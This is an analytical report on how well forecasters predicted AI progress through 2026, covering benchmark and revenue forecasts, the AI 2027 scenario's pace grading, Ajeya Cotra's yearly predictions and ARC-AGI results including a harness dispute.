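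However, the organisers did not count o3's 71.7%, because o3 had five attempts at each problem. Human engineers cannot usually check their work against the hidden tests that decide whether a solution is correct, so the survey accepted only one attempt. By that rule, the record at the end of December 2024 was 62%. Anyone who started from o3's score started about ten points too high, more than the median forecast's seven-point miss. Other respondents started from the older 55%, which would have pulled the median down.

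Epoch AI was puzzled that scores did not end closer to 90%. Faulty problems probably make up only 5% to 10% of the benchmark, too few to explain a score of 81%. But in Epoch AI's own tests, all the models together had solved only 87% of the problems. For the median forecast of 88% to come true, one model would have had to solve slightly more problems than all of these models combined.

Many respondents expected companies to avoid publishing a high Cybench score because it would suggest that their model could help with cyberattacks. Others considered the tasks hard and did not extrapolate from earlier scores. The survey also gave the best score as 35%, because the organisers did not know that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for o1. The median forecast implied a rise of 27 points from 35%. The same rise from 45% would have led to 72%, so the outdated starting score may explain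 about half of the 20-point miss.

On Metaculus, 8 to 12 forecasters answered each of the same questions. Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* shows estimates of 70.3% for Cybench and 70.8% for OSWorld, both closer to the results than the AI Digest survey's medians. Its estimate for SWE-bench Verified, 89.3%, was slightly further from the result than the median. With so few respondents, this is only weak evidence that the Metaculus forecasters were better, and they made the same error about SWE-bench Verified.

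### Ceilings and incomplete tests

Some respondents predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the theoretical maximum that Epoch AI calculated by averaging the ceilings of the seven tasks. Epoch AI suspects that these respondents had not considered the limit. But the ceilings were estimates of what a person could achieve in a week, and the survey's background material put the maximum with unlimited time at around 2.0. A forecast of 1.9 was therefore implausible but not strictly impossible.

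The final RE-Bench score is less certain than its close match with the forecast suggests. The question covered all seven tasks, but the 1.13 came from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of them. The model's overall score would have been 0.98 if it had averaged 0.6 on the other two tasks, and 1.24 if it had averaged 1.5. Epoch AI adds that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, which nobody had tested, might have done better.

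The Cybench result also came from an incomplete test. Planned Obsolescence notes that Anthropic had reimplemented only 39 of the 40 tasks, and that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of them. With the missing task included, the score would have been 80% or 82.5%, and the forecast would have been far too low either way.

OSWorld had a different problem, because its maintainers keep changing it. An update in July 2025 altered most of the tasks, and about a tenth of them depend on live web pages, so the starting score and the result come from somewhat different tests. The result also changed, from 66.3% to 72.6%, after Epoch AI had published its analysis. The forecast was below both figures. Respondents who gave low forecasts often thought the tasks required understanding images of the screen, but models could do many of them without using the graphical interface.

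### Short and long timelines

People who expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030 generally predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. Neither group was clearly more accurate. The group with short timelines averaged −0.014 and the other group 0.059, on a scale where higher is better and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally accurate, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 39% of the time.

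The AI Futures Project observed that respondents had been about right on benchmarks and had a median date of 2030 for human-level machine intelligence, which would "naively" suggest that AI was on track for 2030. But respondents with later dates had done just as well on the benchmarks, so the same reasoning would support their dates too.

The respondents' optimism about AI may also have helped them, as optimism may have helped the experts in the 2022 tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* asked another panel about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026, and the institute concluded from results soon afterwards that this was substantially too low. The benchmarks differ, so the comparison does not show that the AI Digest respondents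 knew more.

### Revenue and usefulness

Respondents also forecast the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, meaning their latest monthly revenue multiplied by twelve. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

Part of the error came from another old number. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, but OpenAI's share of it dated from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Respondents expected revenue to grow about 3.4-fold, which would have taken it from $6.4 billion to about $22 billion. The outdated starting figure therefore accounts for roughly $6 billion of the $14 billion error. The rest arose because revenue grew about 4.8-fold, faster than respondents expected.

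Some respondents may have confused annualised revenue with revenue for the whole year, which would be much lower when sales are rising. Epoch AI doubts that this was the main cause of the low forecasts. Of the 33 respondents who explained their answers, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and only two to the full year. Forecasters on Metaculus also started low. Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024) shows a median of $17.5 billion in March 2025, with a 25% chance of more than $28.3 billion. The estimate later rose to $29.9 billion.

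The contrast between the revenue and benchmark forecasts depends partly on the scale, since benchmark percentages are capped at 100. On Cybench, respondents expected models to fail 38% of the tasks, and the best model failed 18%. Their forecast of the failure rate was off by a factor of two, about the same as their revenue forecast.

Respondents could also give an interval that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of these intervals contained the result, compared with only 58% for revenue. Cybench had the lowest share among the benchmarks, at 70%. Well under half of the respondents gave a valid interval, so these figures describe a minority who may have taken more care than the rest.

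Other forecasts about AI in the world were also mixed. The median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Respondents gave a 60% probability that OpenAI would raise its models' risk rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three questions resolved as yes, for an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. In May 2025 the organisers had expected to declare the weapons question ambiguous because OpenAI had replaced its rating system.

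The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that AI was becoming impressive at the rate people with short timelines expected, but useful at the slower rate people with long timelines expected. Epoch AI thought the survey largely supported this, with revenue as a possible exception. Revenue is a substantial exception, because companies and individuals were paying nearly twice as much for AI as an unusually optimistic group had predicted.

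Even if respondents had known the benchmark scores in advance, they could not have inferred from them how much people would pay for AI. A benchmark counts the tasks a model completes, but a customer may pay nothing until the model is reliable enough for a particular job, then start using it every day. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) suggests that coding agents became reliable enough around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Benchmark tasks can also be tidier than real work. RE-Bench problems give quick feedback on every attempt, while AI researchers work on many things at once, in software with millions of lines of code.

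Revenue is an imperfect measure of usefulness too. It can keep rising as more people start using the models, even after the models stop improving. Anthropic and OpenAI also count revenue differently when customers buy access through a cloud provider. Anthropic records the full price, while OpenAI records only its own share.

By the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project was using several measures to forecast when AI would automate programming. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the most weight to uplift, which is how much AI speeds up programmers' work, and less to revenue and a benchmark of long tasks. It acknowledges that the benchmark is easier to measure than uplift.

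### The 2026 edition

The organisers ran a new survey that closed on 25 January 2026. It included the Remote Labor Index, in which human judges compare an AI's work on a project with a person's. The index is closer to paid work than most benchmarks are. Other questions were about harder mathematics, general capability and the length of tasks that AI can complete.

Manifold opened prediction markets with matching questions. Their odds reflect the views of a few dozen traders, not the survey's respondents, but they show what some forecasters expected in the first months of 2026:

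- **Mathematics:** Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* implied a median of about 64% on the benchmark's hardest level.
- **General capability:** Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* implied about 174 on an index that combines 37 benchmarks. The best score at the start of the year was 154, and the recent trend of 15.5 points a year would have led to about 170.
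- **Remote work:** Manifold's *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score* implied about 30%, with a 26% chance of less than 20% and a 22% chance of at least 50%.

The question about longer tasks used the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. The survey asked how quickly this length was doubling. The answer comes from a line fitted through all the models that set a record in the preceding twelve months, so one unusual measurement affects it less. The odds in Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* implied a little under four months. One trader calculated 3.7 months from the records up to Claude Opus 4.6. At a steady 3.9 months, the horizon would grow about 8.4-fold in a year, from just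 under five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 40 hours.

These benchmark questions remain open until 31 December 2026. The organisers may also count later tests of models released in 2026, so the final scores may take longer to settle.

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue has again grown faster than expected, this time exceeding the companies' own forecasts. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI was budgeting for roughly 2.2-fold growth in 2026 and that Anthropic projected fourfold growth or less. That growth would have raised their revenue from about $21 billion and $9 billion, respectively, at the start of the year to a combined total of at most about $82 billion. You and Bye put the total at $105 billion by August. Anthropic accounted for the excess, with $65 billion by the end of July, when its projection implied no more than $36 billion by December. OpenAI ended November at about $50 billion,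 close to its original budget. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports that this was about the same as two months earlier and 20% below what the company had hoped.

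## Turning misses into a pace of progress: AI 2027 and Ajeya Cotra

The AI Digest survey asked for forecasts for a single day, 31 December 2025. Someone whose forecast was too high knows that progress was slower than they expected, but not what that implies for 2027. A forecast that describes a whole path of progress is more useful for this, because forecasters can compare it with actual progress so far and adjust the later dates.

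*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published on 3 April 2025, describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that builds AI to speed up its own research. During 2027 the company goes from fully automating programming to building superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year for this, but their median dates were somewhat later, so they thought it more likely than not that reality would lag behind the scenario.

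### The four-step rule

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, graded its predictions for 2025 early the following year. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) describes the method in four steps:

1. Write a detailed, concrete trajectory of how the future will go.
2. Wait.
3. Check whether events are roughly on track or heading somewhere else entirely. If they are roughly on track, estimate how fast reality is moving compared with the scenario.
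4. Speed up or slow down the rest of the forecast to match.

The estimate in the third step is a pace multiplier. For a level that both the scenario and reality have reached, it is

pace = time needed in the scenario ÷ time needed in reality.

OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that figure by October, after six months, so the pace was 2 ÷ 6 = 0.33. Counting to the end of June instead would give about 0.5, because a few weeks make a large difference over such a short period.

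When a score has not yet reached the predicted level, one can estimate the pace of progress by dividing the actual gain by the predicted gain. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1, a gain of 2.5 of the 13 predicted points, or 19%. The record was still below 85% at the end of the year.

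### The grades for 2025

Other predictions were much more accurate. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with the predicted $18 billion, and computing power grew mostly as expected.

The grade for METR's time horizon depends on which of two published curves one uses. The horizon at an 80% success rate grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from AI 2027's April 2025 model, chosen to match the scenario's speed. It grew at 0.66 times the pace of the steeper curve in the originally published graph, which contained an error.

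The overall figure also depends on how the predictions are averaged. The mean of the 15 individual predictions was 75% of the scenario's pace and the median was 84%. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, and if those had averaged 100%, the other eight would have averaged only 53%. The AI Futures Project cares more about what AI can do with a given amount of computing, so it averaged within each category before combining the categories. This gave between 58% and 66%, and the group used 65% as its main estimate.

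Uplift, AI's speed-up of research and programming, pulled the estimate down because the authors revised its baseline after writing the scenario. METR had since published a trial in which open-source developers took longer to finish tasks with AI tools than without them, which led the authors to lower their estimate of uplift in early 2025. As an invented example, suppose the scenario assumed an uplift of 1.2 at the start, but the true figure was 1.05 and rose to 1.2 by December. Uplift would then have only reached the scenario's starting value, so its measured pace would be zero despite the progress. AI Futures Project staff conceded to a reader that the change of baseline arguably made the grade unfairly harsh.

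The authors judged most of AI 2027's qualitative predictions to be on pace. AI 2027 predicted agents that could handle errands such as ordering food but would struggle to attract widespread use. But it gave the leading company a lead of three to nine months, and the authors put the real lead at two months or less. These grades are more subjective than the numerical ones because the authors were marking their own work and some predictions used words such as "frequently" without defining them.

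### Moving the dates

In the scenario, the takeoff (the period from automated programming to superintelligence) runs from about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would run from about 32 months (21 ÷ 0.65) to 51 months (33 ÷ 0.65) after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. The other averages give different dates.

| Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
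| 58% | Spring 2028 | End of 2029 |
| 65% | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 75% | Mid-2027 | Late 2028 |
| 84% | Spring 2027 | Mid-2028 |

The authors then corrected for an expected slowdown, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The 65% reflects a period in which companies were rapidly increasing their computing power and hiring more researchers. They expected both to grow more slowly later, which would slow progress until AI could do much of the research itself. They first adjusted their mathematical model of AI progress so that the takeoff happened on the stretched dates if computing power and staff kept growing as before. Then they put the expected slowdown back into the model to get the new dates.

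Stretching the scenario also lengthens the takeoff from 12 months to 18, or to two years with the correction. This is questionable because the speed of a takeoff depends mainly on how strongly AI accelerates its own development, and a shortfall on a 2025 programming test is weak evidence of that. Kokotajlo instead expected full coding automation later, in 2029, but a takeoff of only about one year.

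### How the estimate changed during 2026

By April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland expected faster progress. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports their new median dates for an "automated coder", defined as AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for programming. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was the 65% pace, which implied 2028. Another was that time horizons seemed to be doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, not the 5.5 they had assumed.

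In August, AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. At a 75% pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. The new estimate is not strictly comparable with the old one because the group had dropped both the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the poor result on SWE-bench Verified, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, where it had done well.

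The new pace led Kokotajlo to move his forecast only one month earlier. He was more impressed that three other methods, based on time horizons, uplift and revenue, gave similar dates. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and the group acknowledged that it might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views. The forecasters also still disagreed, despite sharing the same grades. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives medians of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

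Less than three months later, reality appeared to be ahead of the scenario on the measure that had pulled the pace down. METR had investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and, according to Lifland and colleagues, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was multiplying the speed of progress by 1.7, a level the scenario did not reach until five months later. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of this had been less than 4%. They now put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%, assuming no deliberate slowdown.

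Applying a constant multiplier to the scenario's pace could not have predicted this. At 75% of that pace, actual progress by November 2026 would have matched the level the scenario gives for June 2026. On this measure, it matched the level for April 2027, ten months later in the scenario.

The evidence is hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. A true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate would not have surprised METR.

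### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, forecasts one year at a time. She answered the AI Digest survey in December 2024 and overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath. She also predicted revenue of about $17 billion, just over half the actual amount, partly because she relied on the survey's outdated starting figure.

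In January 2026 Cotra published a new set of forecasts on Planned Obsolescence. For each of five fields, she named one task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of the year, and a harder one with about a 20% chance. She therefore expected AI to manage four of the five easier tasks and one of the harder ones. She also forecast several quantities:

| Quantity | Starting value | Median for December 2026 | 20th to 80th percentile |
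|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon at 50% success | 4 hours 49 minutes | 24 hours | 15 to about 40 hours |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 154 | 169 | Not given |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.5 billion | $110 billion | $60 billion to $300 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top issue | 1% | 2% | 1% to 7% |
| Optimists about AI minus pessimists | 4.4 points | 4 points | −10 to 8 points |

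The revenue forecast already looks too low, since Anthropic's figure for July and OpenAI's for November add up to $115 billion.

Cotra abandoned the time-horizon forecast even sooner. The horizon had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, which pointed to somewhat under 20 hours by December. She set her median at 24 hours in case the faster recent trend continued. In February METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after the previous record-holder. One more doubling in the remaining ten months would reach her median. In Planned Obsolescence's *i underestimated ai capabilities again* (2026), she guessed that the true figure would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, which would take about three doublings.

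No system had yet measurably reached 24 hours, and the estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few long tasks, and had often guessed how long they would take a person. But Cotra also noted that the model solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours.

She also doubted that hours remain a good unit for very long tasks. A team can split up a month-long project in a way that isn't useful for an hour of debugging. If AI systems could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might manage a larger project while others did its parts. The measured horizon could then jump from weeks to years without a comparable jump in ability. Cotra did not think this would fully work, because dividing a large project well is itself a long and difficult task.

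### The August scoring

In *Hurtling through 2026*, Cotra (2026) assessed all ten tasks as of 13 August with help from two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol.

| Field | Task at 80% | Status | Task at 20% | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game play | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
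| Video | Make a coherent four-minute story | Close | Make a short film of festival standard | Not done |
| Game design | Make a two-hour visual novel of low commercial quality | Probably done | Make an excellent text adventure or visual novel | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous |

Claude Opus 4.7 finished one version of Pokémon in May after months of play, and Fable finished another in June in about 50 hours. Cotra thought the fairest way to compare a model with a child was by the computing each used. She estimated that a child's brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and that a leading model performs about 4 × 10¹¹ for each token, or piece of text, it processes. A model would have to process 2,500 tokens a second to match the brain, so she concluded that Claude learned the game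 more efficiently than a child. Her comparison leaves out the computing used to train the model and any text about Pokémon in its training data.

The birthday party was unclear because AI seemed able to do every part of the job, but Cotra knew of no case in which it had done the whole job. Fable's answer was that this had probably happened without anyone documenting it, while Sol's was that it probably had not. Cotra leaned towards Sol's answer. Fable's assessment of the video task was also too generous. When Cotra asked for the best examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming. For the visual novel, they cited games sold as almost entirely AI-made. Cotra suspected that people had contributed more to these games than her one-paragraph limit allowed, but thought that a good harness could probably meet her criteria.

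Cotra's forecast about a mathematics paper did not separate doing the mathematics from writing it up. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, with proofs or counterexamples that formal proof checkers had verified. But several people told her that the agents could not explain their research well enough to write the paper themselves. According to the full scoring on Planned Obsolescence (2026), she had mostly been thinking of the mathematics when she made the forecast, and felt that AI had beaten it "in spirit".

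Overall, she judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but the number of successes alone is not enough to show this. If AI had been equally likely to complete each task on any remaining day of the year, her probabilities would imply about 3.7 successes by mid-August, or about 4.6 if progress were 40% faster. The actual count was between two and five, depending on how the ambiguous cases are scored. Her estimate therefore rests on her judgement of how decisively AI had passed some milestones and how close it was to others. It would be easier to defend if she had expected most successes late in the year, which seems natural when systems keep improving.

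### Why Cotra did not raise the larger probabilities

In January, Cotra had also given a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, and a 5% chance that a system would outperform the world's leading experts in every domain. She gave a 2.5% chance that AI could survive and multiply without humans, and a 0.5% chance of an irrecoverable loss of control.

If AI was reaching the smaller milestones faster than expected, one could assume it would reach the larger ones faster by the same factor. With a constant chance per day, a 40% faster pace would raise the 10% forecast to 1 − 0.9^1.4 ≈ 14% for the whole year. By mid-August, however, only about 40% of the forecast period remained, which gives 1 − 0.9^(0.4 × 1.4) ≈ 6%. Neither figure is a serious estimate, because the chance per day probably rises as AI improves. But they show that faster progress than expected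 need not mean a higher probability by the original deadline.

Cotra had different reasons for not adjusting the numbers mechanically. She had chosen the ten tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI. An Olympiad problem comes with a precise question and a way to mark the answer, whereas researchers have to decide which questions are worth asking. Several people she respected had also told her in January that her forecasts were probably somewhat too high, so some of the evidence for faster progress only offset that criticism. She had reasoned similarly in March, when others had called her 10% probability for automated research a little high and the new time horizon made it seem about right again.

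This seems reasonable, although she could have allowed for the selection effect in her original probabilities, because it was already present when she chose the tasks. The effect explains why quick success on the tasks is weaker evidence about research, but not why AI completed them sooner than she expected.

Evidence about AI research itself changed Cotra's views much more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) called METR's November report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She had not worked on the report or seen its redacted parts.

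### Whether one pace can stand for every field

By Cotra's account, AI progress was well ahead of her predictions in mathematics, a little ahead in games, and roughly on track in logistics and video. Averaging these results does not predict when AI will reach a milestone that needs several abilities. Suppose a scenario reaches automated research after 21 months, and that this requires both programming skill and research judgement. If programming advances at the scenario's pace and judgement at half of it, the average pace is 75%, which stretches the forecast to 28 months. But judgement would take 42 months, and so would automated research. In August, Halstead similarly raised the possibility that AI's reasoning and trustworthiness might improve more slowly than its narrow technical skill and delay the automated coder.

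The same acceleration in AI progress can be a doubling on one measure and roughly a tenfold increase on another. Cotra worked backwards from METR's finding that the pace of overall progress had doubled. Part of that progress comes from larger training runs, so if those grow as before, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Improving them takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of labour, so AI must multiply labour by the square of two to three, or four to nine. Better ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which led her to a rough figure of ten for the labour multiplier. A forecaster who compares uplift with benchmark scores therefore has to say which kind of uplift they mean.

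Some forecasts also fail in ways that no multiplier can describe. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviewed Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, and found that its technical forecasts had held up but most of its political, geopolitical and cultural ones had not. *AI 2027* has begun to show the same pattern. In its section for mid-2026, the Chinese government consolidates the country's AI projects and prioritizes acquiring computing power, but the authors had seen no sign of this by August. At 75% of the scenario's pace, it was due in about November 2026, but the speed of technical progress is poor evidence of whether a government will make that choice.

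## ARC-AGI and the claim that scaling would not be enough

François Chollet chose the tasks in ARC-AGI because he thought they would be hard for AI, whereas Cotra chose hers partly because they were easy to specify. Chollet published the first version in 2019 to test whether a system can solve a task unlike any it has seen before, and he later argued that language models failed at it because they mostly recall patterns from their training. Results on ARC-AGI therefore bear more directly on the claim that new methods are needed than scores on MATH or SWE-bench do.

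### What the three versions test

Each task in version 1 shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver must apply the same rule to a new grid. In one public problem, a rectangle covers part of a patterned image and the solver must supply the missing piece. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains that the tasks assume only concepts children acquire by about age four, such as objects and simple counting. Two people who took the private test scored 97% and 98%.

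Every ARC-AGI task has its own rule, so memorising the answers to earlier tasks should not help. Each task also gives only a handful of examples, too few for a system to learn the rule statistically, as it would from thousands. Official scores come from unpublished problems.

Version 2, released in March 2025, has the same format but requires several steps of reasoning. People take about 30 seconds to solve a version 1 task and 300 seconds to solve a version 2 task, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the third version.

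Version 3 of ARC-AGI, released in March 2026, consists of turn-based games on a 64 by 64 grid. The player receives no instructions and must work out the rules and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The score for a level is the square of the ratio between the human reference's number of actions and the system's, so a system that needs twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. A score below 1% can therefore mean that a model finished some levels very inefficiently.

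### The scores from 2020 to 2026

| Version | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| 1 | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| 1 | December 2024 | o3 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times the computing |
| 2 | Spring 2025 | o3 | About 3% |
| 2 | November 2025 | Best competition entry | 24.0% |
| 2 | December 2026 | Best competition entry | 91.3% |
| 3 | March 2026 | Leading models | Below 1% |
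| 3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |

From GPT-3 to GPT-4o, scores on version 1 rose by 1.25 points a year. At that pace, language models would have taken another 57 years to reach 75.7%, the score OpenAI's o3 achieved before the end of 2024. OpenAI had trained o3 on the benchmark's public training tasks, which are meant to teach the format. Chollet still considered the result a surprising advance, writing that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

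The 0% and 5% are scores for general-purpose language models, and specialised programs had done much better. The winner of a 2020 competition scored about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best competition entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a model's parameters during the test using the examples in each task. A forecast of the best score by any system would therefore have needed a much higher starting point than a forecast for language models.

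On ARC-AGI-2, the cost per task fell as scores rose. In late 2025, a harness from the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, at $31 per task. A year later, four teams passed 85% on the private problems with systems that had to run offline on limited hardware, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* puts the competition's computing budget at $50 for 120 tasks, or about $0.42 each.

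Some of the progress on versions 1 and 2 may have come from training on similar tasks. While solving one problem, Gemini 3 used ARC-AGI's numbering for colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the numbering nor ARC-AGI. This is good evidence that its training included ARC-AGI data, but it does not show how much that data raised the score. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that a company could have a model generate millions of new tasks, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked. Few private tasks would then be unfamiliar to the model.

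### Forecasts with and without dates

In a June 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Chollet argued that if language models could really learn from examples in a prompt, they would do very well on ARC puzzles, since even children can solve them. He called the benchmark's resistance to memorisation the "huge blocker" for language models. He made a clear claim about a named benchmark but gave no threshold, deadline or probability. Mike Knoop, who founded ARC Prize with Chollet, argued that language models would not scale to general intelligence, also without giving a date.

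The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2024) answered them in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*. He had GPT-4o write about 5,000 short programs for each problem, each an attempt at the hidden rule. He then showed the model the output of the 12 most promising programs and asked for corrections, which gave about 3,000 more. He chose the final answer by a vote among the programs that reproduced all the examples. The method scored 50% on public problems after six days of development. The corrections alone added 13 points, and each doubling of the number of programs added about 3.

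Greenblatt argued that selecting from a few thousand programs can work only if the model has already learned something about the rule from the examples, because random programs would almost never fit them. Critics replied that a person had studied the benchmark and designed the procedure, so the credit did not belong to GPT-4o alone. The public problems had also probably been in GPT-4o's training data, and an earlier specialised system had scored about as well on them.

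Greenblatt expected ARC-AGI to be "one benchmark among many that just gets solved by scale", which was as undated as Chollet's claim. But he also gave five probabilities:

| Event | Credence |
|---|---|
| Three top engineers with $10 million of computing and a year could get GPT-4o past a typical online worker, for under $100 per problem | 70% |
| The same team could reach 85% | 35% |
| Greenblatt's method would pass a typical online worker if applied to a next-generation model with much better vision | 60% |
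| The same combination would reach 85% | 30% |
| Next-generation models would substantially advance the record | 80% |

The first four events involve experiments that nobody was committed to running. The one-year limit sets no deadline, because it is the length of an imagined project that could begin at any time. The last event has no deadline either.

Six months later, o3 scored 75.7% at about $20 per task. This fits Greenblatt's first forecast, since he had guessed that a typical online worker would score around 70%. The version of o3 that passed 85% used far more computing than his $100 limit allowed. OpenAI did not run his experiment in either case, but the results suggest that the 70% probability he gave his first forecast was reasonable and the 35% he gave his second was perhaps too low. Greenblatt thought his forecasts had been slightly too cautious about AI progress, and said he had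 not expected OpenAI to aim at the benchmark.

Prediction markets supplied dates but were hard to resolve. In the comments on *Will GPT4/Opus report >50% score on ARC in 2024?*, a market on GPT-4 and Claude Opus models, one trader thought Greenblatt's result needed one more percentage point. Another pointed out that the detailed criteria required "at least 50%", which contradicted the title. A third was confident that the result could not count because of how Greenblatt had obtained it.

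In *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?*, a trader bought "yes" at 54% in late 2024, after a paper reported large gains from test-time training. Nobody claimed the prize in time, so a forecast of 54% gets a Brier score of 0.29. But ARC Prize had meanwhile moved the competition from version 1 of the benchmark to version 2, which was harder. It had announced the new version in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), where it also promised to keep the prize open until an efficient, open-source system scored 85%. Anyone who had reached 54% by extrapolating version 1 scores was therefore judged on a harder test, so the miss is weak evidence that they misjudged the pace of AI progress.

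Around the release of ARC-AGI version 3, someone asked Chollet when a leading model would saturate it. According to a Hacker News thread started by intenex, he answered "in about a year", depending on how directly companies targeted the benchmark. He was referring to this prediction when he later said that progress had been twice as fast as he expected.

He gave no probability, so it is unclear how surprised he should have been. If "about a year" was his median and the chance of saturation was the same every month, the chance of it happening within six months was 1 − 0.5^0.5, or about 29%. On those assumptions, Astra arrived early but well within the range he should have considered possible. If he had been 90% sure it would take at least nine months, his forecast was clearly wrong.

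### The harness dispute

The games in version 3 can take hundreds of actions, so the score depends on what the model remembers from one action to the next. ARC Prize gave all the models the same simple harness without tools to compare models from different companies fairly.

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. This puzzled the company, because the same model had solved an open problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identifies two features of the harness that made learning difficult. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of the moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each step, with less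 and less information about how the game had begun.

OpenAI reran the public games with two settings from its own products. One kept the private reasoning, and the other summarised long conversations instead of cutting them off, which OpenAI calls compaction. Sol generated a sixth as much text, and its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48%.

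When ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in September, it used both its standard harness and an adapter with OpenAI's settings. Many reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own launch coverage had made this mistake. The thread started by intenex quotes a note on the ARC-AGI-3 scorecard that estimates about 30% for Sol with OpenAI's settings, which makes a fairer comparison possible:

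| Model | Standard harness | OpenAI's settings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | About 30% (estimate) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

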